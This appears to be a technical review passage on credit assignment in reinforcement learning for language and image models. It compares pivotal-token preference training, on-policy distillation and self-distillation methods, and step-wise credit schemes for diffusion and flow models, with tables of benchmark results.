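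Phi-4's training gives a weak hint of this difference. Its developers used direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour one text over another. One stage used pairs of single tokens from pivotal token search, and another used pairs of whole answers that GPT-4o had judged. The table compares them on GPQA (graduate-level science questions), MATH and ArenaHard (open-ended requests that a language model grades):

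| Preference training | GPQA | MATH | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.3 | 77.1 | 56.7 |
| Pivotal tokens | 53.6 | 80.5 | 66.5 |
| Whole answers | 52.4 | 77.6 | 69.8 |
| Both | 56.1 | 80.4 | 75.4 |

Training on pivotal tokens helped more on MATH, and training on whole answers helped more on ArenaHard. But the two stages used different prompts and amounts of data, and whole-answer training had an advantage on ArenaHard because both used a GPT-4 judge. Hu and colleagues' test with shuffled token weights showed that tokens don't contribute equally in open-ended answers either.

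## Token scores from comparing two models' predictions

Unlike entropy, a second set of predictions for the same text can indicate which of a model's choices was better. Each token's score is the logarithm of a ratio of two probabilities:

$$d_t = \log \frac{q(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi(y_t \mid s_t)}$$

Here $\pi$ is usually the model being trained, and $q$ is the model it is compared with. If $q$ gives a token a probability of 0.6 and $\pi$ gives it 0.2, the score is log 3 = +1.10, and training makes the token more likely. If $q$ gives it 0.05 and $\pi$ gives it 0.5, the score is −2.30. When the two probabilities are equal, the score is zero. Scoring takes only one pass of each model over the finished text and requires no continuations or step labels.

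The scores tend to be negative. Suppose $\pi$ splits its probability evenly between two tokens, to which $q$ gives 0.05 and 0.95. The scores are −2.30 and +0.64, which average −0.83. In general, the average score over tokens sampled from $\pi$ is minus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of $\pi$ from $q$, which measures how far apart the two distributions are and is never negative. A sound answer can therefore have a negative total score. Subtracting the average at each position removes this offset without changing the expected update.

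Nothing in the formula refers to the reward, so the value of the score as credit depends on where $q$ comes from.

### A preference-trained model and its reference

Training on human preferences usually maximizes the reward $R$ minus a penalty, $\beta$ times the KL divergence from a fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The best policy under this objective is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\big(R(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

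where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Direct preference optimization, the method in Phi-4's training, uses this equation in reverse. It treats $\beta$ times the log-ratio of the two models as the answer's reward, and $Z(x)$ cancels when it compares two answers to the same prompt.

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q\**, worked out what this means for single tokens. For text with one reward at the end, define the soft value of a partial answer as

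$$V^*(s) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\exp(R/\beta) \mid s\big]$$

The best policy multiplies the reference probability of each token by the average of $\exp(R/\beta)$ after the token, divided by the same average before it. Taking logarithms gives

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} = V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$$

A token's score is thus a change in value, like the true advantage, and the scores of all the tokens in an answer add up to the answer's reward minus the soft value of the prompt.

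However, the soft value differs from the ordinary one. If the reference model has the success rates in the multiplication example, then with $\beta = 1$ the 78 gets −0.76 and the 68 gets +0.12, close to the true advantages of −0.72 and +0.18. With $\beta = 0.1$, the 78 gets only −0.27, because the best policy at that setting would recover from the slip 99.9% of the time, so the slip has little effect on it. The score describes the slip's consequences for that policy rather than for the model in training, which recovers 5% of the time.

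The identity is exact for whatever reward the trained model represents, but that reward may be wrong. Preference data only compares whole answers, while the soft value at each token depends on every possible continuation, including many that no one has rated.

Cui, Yuan and colleagues turned the identity into a training method, PRIME, in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (2025). PRIME trains a model so that its summed log-ratio against a reference model predicts whether an answer is right, then uses the log-ratio at each token as a process reward. It needs only labels for whether final answers are right, so it can keep updating the reward model on the policy's latest samples. This avoids much of the extra work that DeepSeek found in retraining a grader. But, like other methods that learn only from whether the final answer is right, PRIME can't detect false statements that don't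 change that result.

### A stronger teacher

In on-policy distillation, a student model writes the answers, and a stronger teacher model supplies $q$. Older forms of distillation train the student on text the teacher wrote, so the student may never see what to do after a mistake the teacher doesn't make, and its errors then compound over a long answer.

In Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, the student generates an answer, the teacher processes it once, and each token's advantage is the teacher's log-probability for that token minus the student's. Training then uses an ordinary policy gradient. Unfinished answers work too, because the scores don't depend on a final result. Each token's advantage excludes the scores of later tokens, so a token isn't penalized for leading into a passage where the two models diverge. The lab tried including later scores and saw no improvement.

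In one example, the student treats a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic and overlooks that the ice melts. The largest penalties fall on the tokens that begin the misguided phrases. The wrong final answer gets almost no penalty, because it is predictable from the text before it. The true advantages in the multiplication example had the same pattern.

The case for the method rests largely on cost. Thinking Machines Lab quotes these results from the technical report on Qwen3, a 2025 model family. Both methods started from a model that had already learned from a teacher's text:

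| Training | AIME 2024 | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.0 | not reported |
| + reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 17,920 |
| + on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 1,800 |

In the lab's own run, an 8-billion-parameter student improved from 60% to 70% on the same test in about 150 steps. The lab estimates that supervised training on teacher text would have needed 9 times as much compute to reach 70%, or 30 times if the teacher first had to write the text. The lab got these figures by extending a trend line from 400,000 examples to two million, without running the larger experiment.

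The developers of Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 also used the method after pre-training and reported substantial gains, according to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026).

### What the extra information is about

Thinking Machines Lab attributes the savings to how much information a model learns from each episode. In reinforcement learning this is a fixed number of bits however long the episode is, while in distillation it grows with the number of tokens. To test this, the lab trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics with 70 steps of reinforcement learning, then distilled the result into a fresh copy of the base model, which reached the teacher's level in fewer than 10 steps. Including the effects of shorter answers and smaller batches, the lab estimates that distillation used 50 to 100 times less compute.

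This shows that copying a policy is much faster than finding it, but not that distillation can replace reinforcement learning, because a reinforcement learning run produced the teacher. If that run takes 100 units of compute and the copying takes 1 or 2, the distilled model takes 101 or 102 in total. Distillation saves compute when many students learn from one teacher. For ten students like the one in the test, one run and ten rounds of copying would take 110 to 120 units, compared with 1,000 for ten separate runs.

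Only some of the additional bits concern the task, and others just describe the teacher. A teacher that prefers "thus" to "so" supplies information every time the student chooses between them, but the choice doesn't affect whether the answer is right. In another of the lab's experiments, the student trained on a single calculus problem for 20 steps, with 256 answers per step, and came close to the teacher's competition score. Since one problem can't contain the mathematics of a whole competition, the student must mostly have copied the teacher's general way of working.

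The teacher can be an earlier version of the student, which avoids training a separate model. The lab further trained Qwen3-8B on a mixture of company documents and chat, which lowered its score for following instructions from 85% to 79%. Distillation from the original Qwen3-8B then raised the score to 83%, and the model kept what it had learned from the documents.

A higher benchmark score doesn't necessarily make a model a good teacher. Li and colleagues identify two conditions for successful teaching. The first is that the teacher and student reason in compatible ways, which they measured by how much the two models' highest-ranked tokens overlap at each point in the student's text. Two 4-billion-parameter teachers had broadly similar benchmark scores, but the one with the greater initial overlap taught a 1.7-billion-parameter student better. The other teacher's overlap with its student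 caught up during training, but that student's accuracy did not.

The second condition is that the teacher has learned something the student's training didn't include. A 7-billion-parameter teacher from the same training pipeline as the student helped little, but a version of it with further reinforcement learning helped much more.

Li and colleagues also reversed the usual direction of distillation by training JustRL-1.5B, a small model that had improved through reinforcement learning, with its earlier version as the teacher. JustRL fell back almost exactly to its earlier level. Using a 7-billion-parameter relative of that earlier version as the teacher lowered JustRL to about the same level, even though the larger model scored slightly higher than JustRL. Thinking Machines Lab calls the distillation reward "unhackable" because a low divergence always means behavior to which the teacher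 assigns high probability, but in these experiments becoming more like the teacher made the student worse.

Li and colleagues got some failing student-teacher pairs to work by first training the student on text the teacher generated, or by using prompts from the teacher's own training. They also found that the scores became less reliable further into an answer, and that instability started at late tokens and spread to earlier ones. Longer answers therefore provide more scores, but the amount of useful information does not necessarily grow in proportion.

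### The same model with the solution in view

The developer of the strongest available model has no stronger model to use as a teacher. But the same model can supply both sets of probabilities, because it predicts text differently after reading a solution or an error message. It writes an answer from the question alone, then processes that answer again, without generating new text, with the solution or error message added to its prompt.

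Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, used a written solution as the additional information and called the method OPSD, for on-policy self-distillation. They kept the teacher's weights fixed at their starting values and compared the two distributions over the whole vocabulary, which did better than comparing only the probabilities of the sampled tokens. The table gives average accuracy on four sets of competition problems, using the best checkpoint of each run:

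| Model | Before | Imitating solutions | GRPO | OPSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50.0 | 50.0 | 51.3 | 52.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 48.3 | 49.6 | 49.6 | 50.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28.8 | 28.0 | 30.5 | 30.0 |

OPSD and GRPO differ by less than one point in accuracy. OPSD's larger benefit is that it generates fewer tokens. It used one answer of at most 1,024 tokens per problem, while GRPO used eight of up to 16,384 tokens each. On the 4B model, OPSD needed 8 to 12 times fewer generated tokens for comparable accuracy. However, OPSD had full solutions and GRPO had only a check of the final answer, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of better information from that of finer credit assignment. Zhao and colleagues also report that the teacher's prompt used Qwen3's chat format but the student's did not, so part of each token's score may reflect the format rather than the solution.

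### SDPO, and an experiment that separates feedback from credit

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026) replaces the written solution with feedback that training already produces. Its method, SDPO, shows the model an error message, a failed test or a successful answer from the same group. In one example, the model writes a function that returns the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback is "Don't include n." When the model processes its code again with this feedback in the prompt, the token probabilities change mainly at the end of the range, where the code has to change. SDPO scores the most likely alternatives at each position as well as the token the model wrote.

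On 131 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, Qwen3-8B reached 48.8% with SDPO and 41.2% with GRPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final score with a quarter of the samples. Both methods trained the model on the same problems used to test it, with half of the tests held back. The scores measure how well each method learns these problems and don't show whether the skill transfers to new ones.

SDPO can beat GRPO for two reasons. The error messages contain more information than a pass or fail, and the token scores let the update vary from token to token. Hübotter and colleagues separated these effects by giving every token in an answer the average of that answer's SDPO scores. Like GRPO, this version uses one number per answer, but the number comes from the richer feedback. It clearly beat GRPO. Scoring each position separately did better than averaging, and scoring many candidate tokens at each position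 did better still.

Rich feedback and fine-grained credit both helped, and the feedback was useful even without the fine-grained credit. Error messages also produce a usable averaged score when every answer in a group fails, so some of the gain may come from problems that GRPO has to skip.

The results also depended on the kind of feedback. After 60 steps, SDPO reached 39.9% with test results and error messages alone, 42.6% with successful answers alone, and 48.3% with both. Adding the model's own failed attempt to the teacher's prompt lowered this to 44.5%, because it biased the teacher towards repeating the attempt.

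SDPO can also work when the only feedback is whether an answer is right or wrong, by showing the model a successful answer from the same group. Across two models tested on science questions and tool use, it averaged 70.2%, compared with 66.6% for GRPO. Most of that lead comes from one of the ten comparisons, chemistry with Olmo3-7B-Instruct, where SDPO scored 80.0% and GRPO 56.7%. With settings tuned for that case alone, GRPO reached 67.7%. GRPO won both biology comparisons. SDPO's answers were on average about a third as long as GRPO's and had fewer loops in which the model keeps writing "Wait" and repeating a calculation.

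Hübotter and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B on individual programming problems that it almost never solved. On the nine hardest problems, SDPO found a solution within 2,750 attempts 53% of the time, compared with 42% for repeated sampling from an unchanged model. The paper's headline figure of three times fewer attempts is for reaching a 22% chance of success on these problems. The average number of attempts fell by much less, from 2,180 to 1,739, with each failed run counted as 2,750 attempts.

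The method depends on the model's ability to use feedback. It did worse than GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Mixing in GRPO's advantage helped the smallest Qwen3 model but slightly hurt the larger ones.

### What a self-teacher's score measures

Bayes' rule gives the self-teacher's score a meaning under ideal conditions. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation*, assume that the predictions with and without the feedback $z$ belong to one consistent joint distribution. Then

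$$\log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid s_t, z)}{\pi(y_t \mid s_t)} = \log \frac{P(z \mid s_t, y_t)}{P(z \mid s_t)}$$

so a token scores well if it makes the feedback easier to predict. If $z$ were simply the fact that the answer succeeds, the 78 would get log(0.05/0.77) = −2.73 and the 68 would get +0.21. This is the logarithm of the ratio in hindsight credit assignment, and it ranks the tokens correctly.

Real feedback is longer, and a token can make it more predictable without helping to solve the problem. For example, any Python code makes a Python error message easier to predict. On one programming problem, Shen and colleagues found that "import" and the phrase "To solve this problem efficiently" scored about as highly as the choice of algorithm.

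Their correction, CREDIT, keeps the answer and the feedback but swaps in a different problem. A token that remains probable there is generic. CREDIT subtracts a fraction $\lambda$ of its log-probability under the swapped problem from its score, at a cost of about 1% in training time. The average accuracy on science questions and tool use was:

| Model | GRPO | SDPO | CREDIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 58.4 | 66.0 | 67.0 |
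| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 54.6 | 63.8 | 68.2 |

More than half of CREDIT's lead over SDPO with OLMo comes from biology, where the confidence intervals are about ±11 points. Its lead on LiveCodeBench was 1.7 points. The best values of $\lambda$ were between 0.05 and 0.1, and accuracy fell steadily at larger values. If the generic part were pure error, removing more of it should have helped, so either some of it is useful or one unrelated problem gives a poor estimate of it.

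### Three checks on privileged information

*Privileged Likelihood is not Automatically Value* (Nguyen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed criticism. The score measures how privileged information, which only the teacher sees, changes the model's prediction, whereas a token's action value measures how the token changes the expected result. Nguyen and colleagues propose checking whether the score tracks success, whether the feedback was written about the answer it scores, and how the training loss uses the score.

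They trained gpt-oss-20b on mathematics and tested it on AIME 2025. For each answer, another language model wrote a helpful explanation $c^+$ and a plausible but wrong one $c^-$. A token's score was the log-ratio of its probabilities given the two explanations. If conditioning on these explanations were equivalent to conditioning on success and failure, Bayes' rule would again guarantee the right ranking, with scores of −4.15 for the 78 and +1.74 for the 68, but this guarantee doesn't hold for ordinary explanations.

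For the first check, the researchers averaged the token scores over each answer and calculated the AUC, the probability that a random correct answer scores higher than a random incorrect one. The AUC was 0.505, where chance is 0.5, and fell to 0.474 after they adjusted for length. The model's token probabilities didn't reflect the necessary information, even though it was available. An outside judge with the same material picked the better solution about 94% of the time.

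They also compared the model's predictions with and without the helpful explanation. The average score was −0.033 for correct answers and −0.050 for incorrect ones. This kind of score is negative on average by construction, although they treat the negative average for correct answers as a fault. The small gap between the two averages is better evidence that the score is a poor indicator of correctness.

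Nguyen and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they argue that a score which fails this check can't rank tokens correctly. Suppose a correct answer starts at a value of 0.5, falls by 0.3 and then rises by 0.8, and an incorrect one starts at the same value, rises by 0.3 and then falls by 0.8. If the score exaggerates the first change in each answer threefold, the totals are −0.1 for the correct answer and +0.1 for the incorrect one, although the score has the right sign at every step. Still, such distortions would have to be large and systematic to make a good score fail the check across a whole test set.

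The second check concerns feedback written after reading the answer. Feedback such as "Do not divide by 4" fits an answer that divides by 4, so the score may partly measure whether the two texts match. Feedback written about the answer itself gave an AUC of 0.588. With feedback from another answer to the same problem, one version gave 0.512, and another gave 0.416 over all answers but 0.587 among answers to the same problem. Switching to feedback from another answer therefore didn't produce a reliable score. Shen and colleagues saw a related failure in training. When their self-teacher received the model's own reasoning but no solution, accuracy rose to 57.1% and then fell to 26.7%.

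For the third check, Nguyen and colleagues added the token scores to the outcome advantage in five ways. Some versions limited extreme scores or reduced the weight of tokens with low entropy, and others penalized drift from a reference model:

| Training | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | 64.2 |
| Scores, less weight at low entropy | 33.9 |
| Scores, extremes limited | 27.5 |
| Both | 30.0 |
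| Full drift penalty | 24.2 |
| Partial drift penalty | 25.0 |

All five ended at least 30 points below the model trained on outcome rewards alone. They gave complete final answers more often than that model did, so missing answers don't explain the loss. Drift from the reference model doesn't seem to explain it either, because the two penalties limited drift without raising accuracy. In a separate analysis, the 10% of tokens with the highest entropy received 57% to 71% of the total magnitude of the token advantages.

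Even with an AUC near 0.5, the scores may not average out like noise, because a score unrelated to success can still push the same way in every answer. The helpful explanations often hid numbers and included advice on format, while the wrong ones stated their numbers, so the scores could have rewarded a style. This makes the result weaker evidence about self-distillation in general, since another pair of explanations might do better, but it shows how easily privileged text can introduce an unintended goal.

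The same researchers also report success training Qwen3-8B with SDPO on biology questions. With only the correct answer as privileged information, the model improved from 31.5% to 58.3% without a reasoning trace (AUC 0.924) and from 26.3% to 54.3% with one (AUC 0.813). They conclude that the first check is a useful screen before training, but two settings that differ in model, subject and feedback are weak evidence for that. A high AUC may also come mostly from the final answer, which a model that has seen the correct answer can recognize at once. It would then be weak evidence about the reasoning before the answer.

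Other work that Nguyen and colleagues review has mixed results. Ichihara and colleagues found that a worked solution to a different problem, even a corrupted one, preserved much of OPSD's gain. Several other methods, including OPPO and SC-GRPO, combine token scores with a verifier's reward and report improvements. But all five failed runs also included the outcome reward, so adding it does not by itself prevent failure. A good result on the first check does not rule out failure either, because Li and colleagues found that even teachers that failed to improve their students gave higher scores to correct answers overall.

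## Credit across the denoising steps of an image

An image generator typically takes 10 to 50 denoising steps to turn noise into a picture. Each step can count as one action, so the advantages and value estimates developed for text also apply to images. But half-finished pictures are hard to judge, because most reward models were trained on finished ones.

### Denoising as a sequence of actions

DDPO, which Black and colleagues introduced in 2023, was an early method of this kind. Liao, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *CoCA*, describe its setup. The state is the noisy image $x_t$ together with the prompt, the action is the slightly cleaner image $x_{t-1}$, and the only reward comes after the last step. The network sets the mean $\mu_\theta$ of the next image, and the sampler adds Gaussian noise with a known standard deviation $s_t$. The log-probability of a step is therefore

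$$\log \pi_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t) = -\frac{\|x_{t-1} - \mu_\theta(x_t)\|^2}{2 s_t^2} + \text{constant}$$

Training can multiply the gradient of this expression by an advantage, just as it does for a token. Suppose the network sets the mean brightness of one pixel to 0.30 and the noise raises it to 0.35. A positive advantage moves the mean towards 0.35, and a negative one moves it away. (Most current models work on a compressed version of the image, called a latent, but the calculation is the same.)

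DDPO gives every denoising step the same final reward. When Liao and colleagues ran it on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a learned aesthetic score as the reward, the score for animals left out of training rose from 5.63 to 6.83.

Newer image generators are often flow models. Training mixes a clean image $x_0$ with noise $x_1$ to get $x_t = (1-t)x_0 + t x_1$, and the network learns to predict the velocity $v = x_1 - x_0$. To generate an image, the sampler starts from noise at $t = 1$ and repeatedly subtracts $v\,\Delta t$ until it reaches $t = 0$. Every step is deterministic once the starting noise is fixed, so training has no alternative steps to make more or less likely.

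Flow-GRPO, from 2025, solves this by adding fresh noise at each step and removing slightly more of the predicted noise $\hat{x}_1$ to compensate. In the form that He, Fu and colleagues (2025) give in *TempFlow-GRPO*, with time running backwards, the step is

$$x_{t-\Delta t} = x_t - \Big[v_\theta + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\,\hat{x}_1\Big]\Delta t + \sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta t}\;\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is standard Gaussian noise and $\sigma_t$ controls its size. With small steps, the noisy images at each $t$ have the same distribution as under the deterministic sampler. (Savani, Kveton and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models*, print the correction with the opposite sign, which would put predicted noise back in.)

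The rest is ordinary GRPO, and every step of an image gets that image's normalized score as its advantage. Broadcasting works well here too. In *Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects*, Tong, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran Flow-GRPO on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The score on GenEval, which checks objects, counts and colours, rose from 0.60 to 0.97. In a separate run, the accuracy of text inside images rose from 45% to 96%.

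### Layout first, texture later

Natural images have most of their energy in large, smooth shapes and little in fine detail, while Gaussian noise is equally strong at every scale. Savani and colleagues express this as a signal-to-noise ratio for each spatial frequency $k$:

$$\text{SNR}_t(k) = \left(\frac{1-t}{t}\right)^2 \frac{1}{|k|^\alpha}$$

Suppose $\alpha = 2$, and let frequency 1 be the one at which the image's energy matches that of the noise. At that frequency, signal and noise are equally strong at $t = 0.5$. For detail ten times finer, they are equally strong only at $t = 0.09$, near the end of denoising. The early steps can therefore settle where the apples and the plate go, but the grain of the wood is settled in later steps.

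He et al. measured how much the noise at each denoising step affects the reward. They used the deterministic sampler for all steps but one, and recorded how much the noise at that step changed the final PickScore, a learned measure of human preference. Across 200 prompts with 24 images each, the standard deviation of the score was highest when the noise was added in the first three steps and close to zero for steps 6 to 8. Part of this pattern comes from the sampler, which adds more noise in early steps, so the measurement reflects both how sensitive the image is at a step and how much noise was added there.

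Tong and colleagues found a similar pattern in training. Adding noise at only 8 of the 10 steps improved results slightly, since the last one or two steps hardly affected the image. Restricting the noise to 4 steps made results much worse, so the middle steps matter.

Equal credit also doesn't mean equal updates. The noise schedule that He and colleagues take from Flow-GRPO is $\sigma_t = a\sqrt{t/(1-t)}$, with $a$ a constant. With equal step lengths, the gradient with respect to the predicted velocity then contains the factor

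$$\sqrt{\frac{1-t}{t}}$$

This factor is 0.33 at $t = 0.9$ and 3 at $t = 0.1$. If both steps get the same advantage, the late one counts nine times as much, although it can change the picture far less. A true advantage would be close to zero at the late step and offset the larger factor, but the broadcast advantage doesn't do this because most of it comes from what happened at other steps.

### Branching at one step

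He and colleagues use their measurement as a training signal in their method, TempFlow-GRPO. The sampler runs deterministically to step $k$, adds noise there to create several branches, and finishes each branch deterministically. Any difference in reward between branches from the same starting noise must come from the noise added at step $k$. The experiments used six branches from each of four starting images of pure noise, which gives a group size of 24, the same as in Flow-GRPO.

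This is the idea behind VinePPO. Unlike in text generation, nothing random happens after the branch, so a single completion gives the branch's exact reward under the deterministic sampler. *Reward Score Matching* (2026) also relates the method to "vine sampling", an older technique for reducing noise in reinforcement learning, and notes that BranchGRPO branches recursively instead.

He and colleagues also multiply each step's loss by the size of its noise, $\sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta t}$, which cancels the factor above and gives steps of equal length equal weight. This can also help because dividing the rewards in each group by their standard deviation makes the tiny differences between late branches look as large as the differences between early ones. If reward differences grow in proportion to the noise, multiplying by the noise restores much of the scale that the division removed.

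### Scoring the picture before and after a step

Branching needs several samples for every step it examines. Stepwise-Flow-GRPO, the method of Savani and colleagues, gets a credit for every step of a single trajectory. At any point, the velocity gives a prediction of the clean image:

$$\hat{x}_0 = x_t - t\,v_\theta(x_t)$$

The reward model scores the predicted final image before and after each step, and the difference is the step's gain. Suppose an image takes three steps, and the predicted reward starts at 0.40 and becomes 0.55, 0.50 and 0.70 after each step. The gains are +0.15, −0.05 and +0.20. They add up to 0.30, the final reward minus the reward predicted from the starting noise. Flow-GRPO would give all three steps the same advantage, based only on how 0.70 compares with the final rewards of the other images in the group.

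The training code then subtracts the mean gain and divides by the standard deviation, both computed over all steps and images in the group. Normalizing each step separately would inflate the small differences at late steps, the same problem He and colleagues correct with their weights. All images in a group share their starting noise, so the noise can't make one look better than the others.

Savani and colleagues report that this converges faster than Flow-GRPO and ends at a higher reward. The credit rule is only one of two changes in their full method. The other replaces Flow-GRPO's sampler with one that leaves less visible noise in the final images, because noisy images degrade the reward model's scores.

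The gains have the form of potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged as long as each step's return includes all later gains. Stepwise-Flow-GRPO, however, credits each step only with its own gain. This corresponds to $\lambda = 0$ in generalized advantage estimation, and it is correct if the score of the predicted image equals the expected final reward. Otherwise, the method greedily rewards steps that improve the current prediction, even when another choice would lead to a better final image.

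Suppose the second step in the example removed an apple from the wrong place. The picture looked emptier and scored lower, but the third step could then put the apple where it belonged. The second step gets a credit of −0.05 even though it made the final +0.20 possible.

Savani and colleagues cite a result that greedy training is near-optimal when rewards never fall and show diminishing returns. They don't check these conditions for their reward models, and the dips in their reward curves conflict with the first condition.

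Tong and colleagues try to account for delayed effects. Their method, TP-GRPO, also uses gains, but it looks for turning points, where the reward stops moving against its overall trend and starts moving with it. A turning point gets the whole change from that step to the final image instead of its own gain. The first step gets the same treatment if it moves in the direction of the overall trend. Before normalization, the example gives:

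| Credit | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own gain | +0.15 | −0.05 | +0.20 |
| TP-GRPO | +0.30 | −0.05 | +0.20 |
| Own gain and all later gains | +0.30 | +0.15 | +0.20 |

TP-GRPO raises the credit of the first step, but the second step, which removed the apple, still gets −0.05. The rule gives extra credit to a step that reverses a decline, but not to one that lowers the reward to make a later improvement possible. Including all later gains does credit that step, but it also makes the step's credit depend on everything that happens afterwards, whether or not the step caused it.

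Tong and colleagues compared the methods on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with 10 sampling steps in training and groups of 24 images. Each task had its own training run. The quality columns give DeQA, a measure of image quality that training didn't use, on a separate set of prompts:

| Training | GenEval (%) | Quality | Text accuracy (%) | Quality | PickScore | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
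| Before RL | 60.3 | 3.83 | 45.5 | 3.83 | 21.44 | 3.83 |
| Flow-GRPO | 96.7 | 3.86 | 95.8 | 3.46 | 24.02 | 3.97 |
| TempFlow-GRPO, branching only | 97.0 | 3.40 | 96.9 | 2.76 | 24.45 | 3.86 |
| TP-GRPO | 97.1 | 3.96 | 97.2 | 3.25 | 24.73 | 3.96 |
| TP-GRPO, stricter turning points | 97.3 | 3.98 | 96.5 | 3.48 | 24.67 | 3.99 |

On the first two tasks, broadcasting comes so close to a perfect score that finer credit can add little. PickScore has no such limit, and there TP-GRPO adds 0.7 to Flow-GRPO's gain of 2.6. In runs without a penalty for drifting from the original model, TP-GRPO needed about 700 training steps to match what Flow-GRPO reached after 2,300. It also stayed ahead at equal computing time, even though it has to complete the image from every intermediate state.

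On every task, branching raised the trained score but lowered image quality, with the largest drop in quality for text. Better credit assignment can make a model exploit a narrow reward faster. The comparison is somewhat unfair to TempFlow-GRPO because Tong and colleagues left out its noise weights to isolate the effect of branching.

### Rewards for blurred predictions

The prediction $\hat{x}_0$ is an average over all the clean images that could have led to the current noisy one. Early in denoising, those images differ widely, so their average is blurry. A reward model trained on sharp photographs and finished artwork may give this blurry image an arbitrary score.

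Even a perfect reward model can lead to misassigned credit, because the reward of an average image isn't the average of the possible images' rewards. Suppose the prompt asks for one apple, and the noisy image could still become an apple on the left or an apple on the right. Either result would earn a reward of 1. The average image shows two faint apples, so a checker that counts them gives 0. When a later step settles on the left side, the predicted reward jumps to 1, and that step gets full credit for a choice that didn't affect the final reward.

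Savani and colleagues reduce the blur by taking five short deterministic steps from each intermediate state instead of predicting the clean image in one jump. Tong and colleagues run the deterministic sampler to the end from each intermediate state. For 10 sampling steps, this adds 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 steps per image to the 10 that generate the image itself.

A complete deterministic run gives the reward model a single sharp image. The result reflects that image alone, although Tong and colleagues describe it as an average over the possible noisy continuations. The deterministic and noisy samplers produce the same distribution of images over all starting points, but from a given state the deterministic sampler always produces the same image. If 60% of noisy continuations from that state would get the count right, the deterministic run still scores either 0 or 1. The gain is therefore a noisy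 estimate of the step's true advantage, and repeating the same run doesn't make it more accurate.

### Progress towards the final image

CoCA, the method of Liao and colleagues, avoids scoring unfinished pictures. It compares each intermediate latent with the final one, using cosine similarity, and divides the final reward in proportion to how much the similarity increased:

$$w_t = \frac{\Delta\text{Sim}_t}{\sum_k \Delta\text{Sim}_k}, \qquad \hat{r}_t = w_t\, R$$

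The method smooths the similarity by averaging it over windows of five steps. If the similarity rises from 0.1 to 0.6, 0.8 and then 0.9 over three steps, the steps get 62.5%, 25% and 12.5% of the reward. The method needs no second network or additional reward scores.

Liao and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 separately on four learned rewards. TDPO, one of the baselines, trains a critic to estimate a value at each step. The table gives scores on prompts held out from training:

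| Training | Aesthetic | PickScore | ImageReward | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 5.63 | 21.67 | 0.53 | 27.69 |
| DDPO | 6.83 | 21.81 | 1.01 | 28.44 |
| Reward spread evenly | 6.77 | 21.85 | 0.89 | 28.37 |
| TDPO | 7.27 | 21.96 | 0.94 | 28.61 |
| CoCA | 7.41 | 22.27 | 1.32 | 29.15 |

Spreading the reward evenly didn't help, so the benefit comes from the weights. CoCA's gains were less consistent when it was added to DanceGRPO, a method similar to Flow-GRPO. With HPSv2 as the only reward, CoCA raised the HPSv2 score from 37.13 to 37.20. With both HPSv2 and a measure of how well the image matches the prompt as rewards, the gains were 1.37 and 1.26 points.

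When Liao and colleagues replaced the similarity with the reward of the predicted clean image, the held-out aesthetic score fell from 7.41 to 6.56, below plain DDPO's score. This is evidence against scoring one-jump predictions on an older model, but weaker evidence about the sharper completions of Savani and colleagues or Tong and colleagues.

CoCA measures how far each step moved the latent towards the final image, not whether the step was good. When the image is poor, the steps that moved the latent furthest get the most blame, even if they placed the objects correctly. Liao and colleagues say that their weights aren't a causal attribution. They claim that redistribution leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged, but because the weights depend on the final image, this claim has the same gap as the one for attention and Shapley credits in text.

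### A separate schedule for each reward

Many developers train on several rewards at once, and these may become informative at different denoising steps. *ReCAST* (Chen, Ban and colleagues, 2026) varies each reward's weight with the noise level, so each reward has its own schedule over the steps. It builds on DiffusionNFT, which doesn't use the Gaussian policy above. DiffusionNFT adds noise to finished images and, at each noise level, trains the model towards the better images and away from the worse ones.

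One way to find the denoising steps at which a reward is informative is to take a good image, add noise, have the model complete it 16 times and average the rewards. With little noise, the completions keep the quality of the original. As the noise increases, the average reward falls towards the model's usual level. The fall in the logarithm of this average between two neighbouring noise levels measures how much of the reward the step between them determines. The good images come from a stronger generator, GPT Image 1.5, because the model's own images rarely scored high enough to show a clear fall.

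ReCAST then builds a table of weights with one row per reward and one column per step. Each row adds up to the share that the developer assigned to that reward, and all columns have the same total, so no step dominates. Take two equally important rewards and two steps. If the first reward gains three times as much at the early step as at the late one, and the second gains equally at both, the weights come out as:

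| | Early step | Late step |
|---|---|---|
| First reward | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Second reward | 0.19 | 0.31 |

Although the second reward isn't weighted toward either step on its own, it moves to the late step because the first reward takes up more of the early step.

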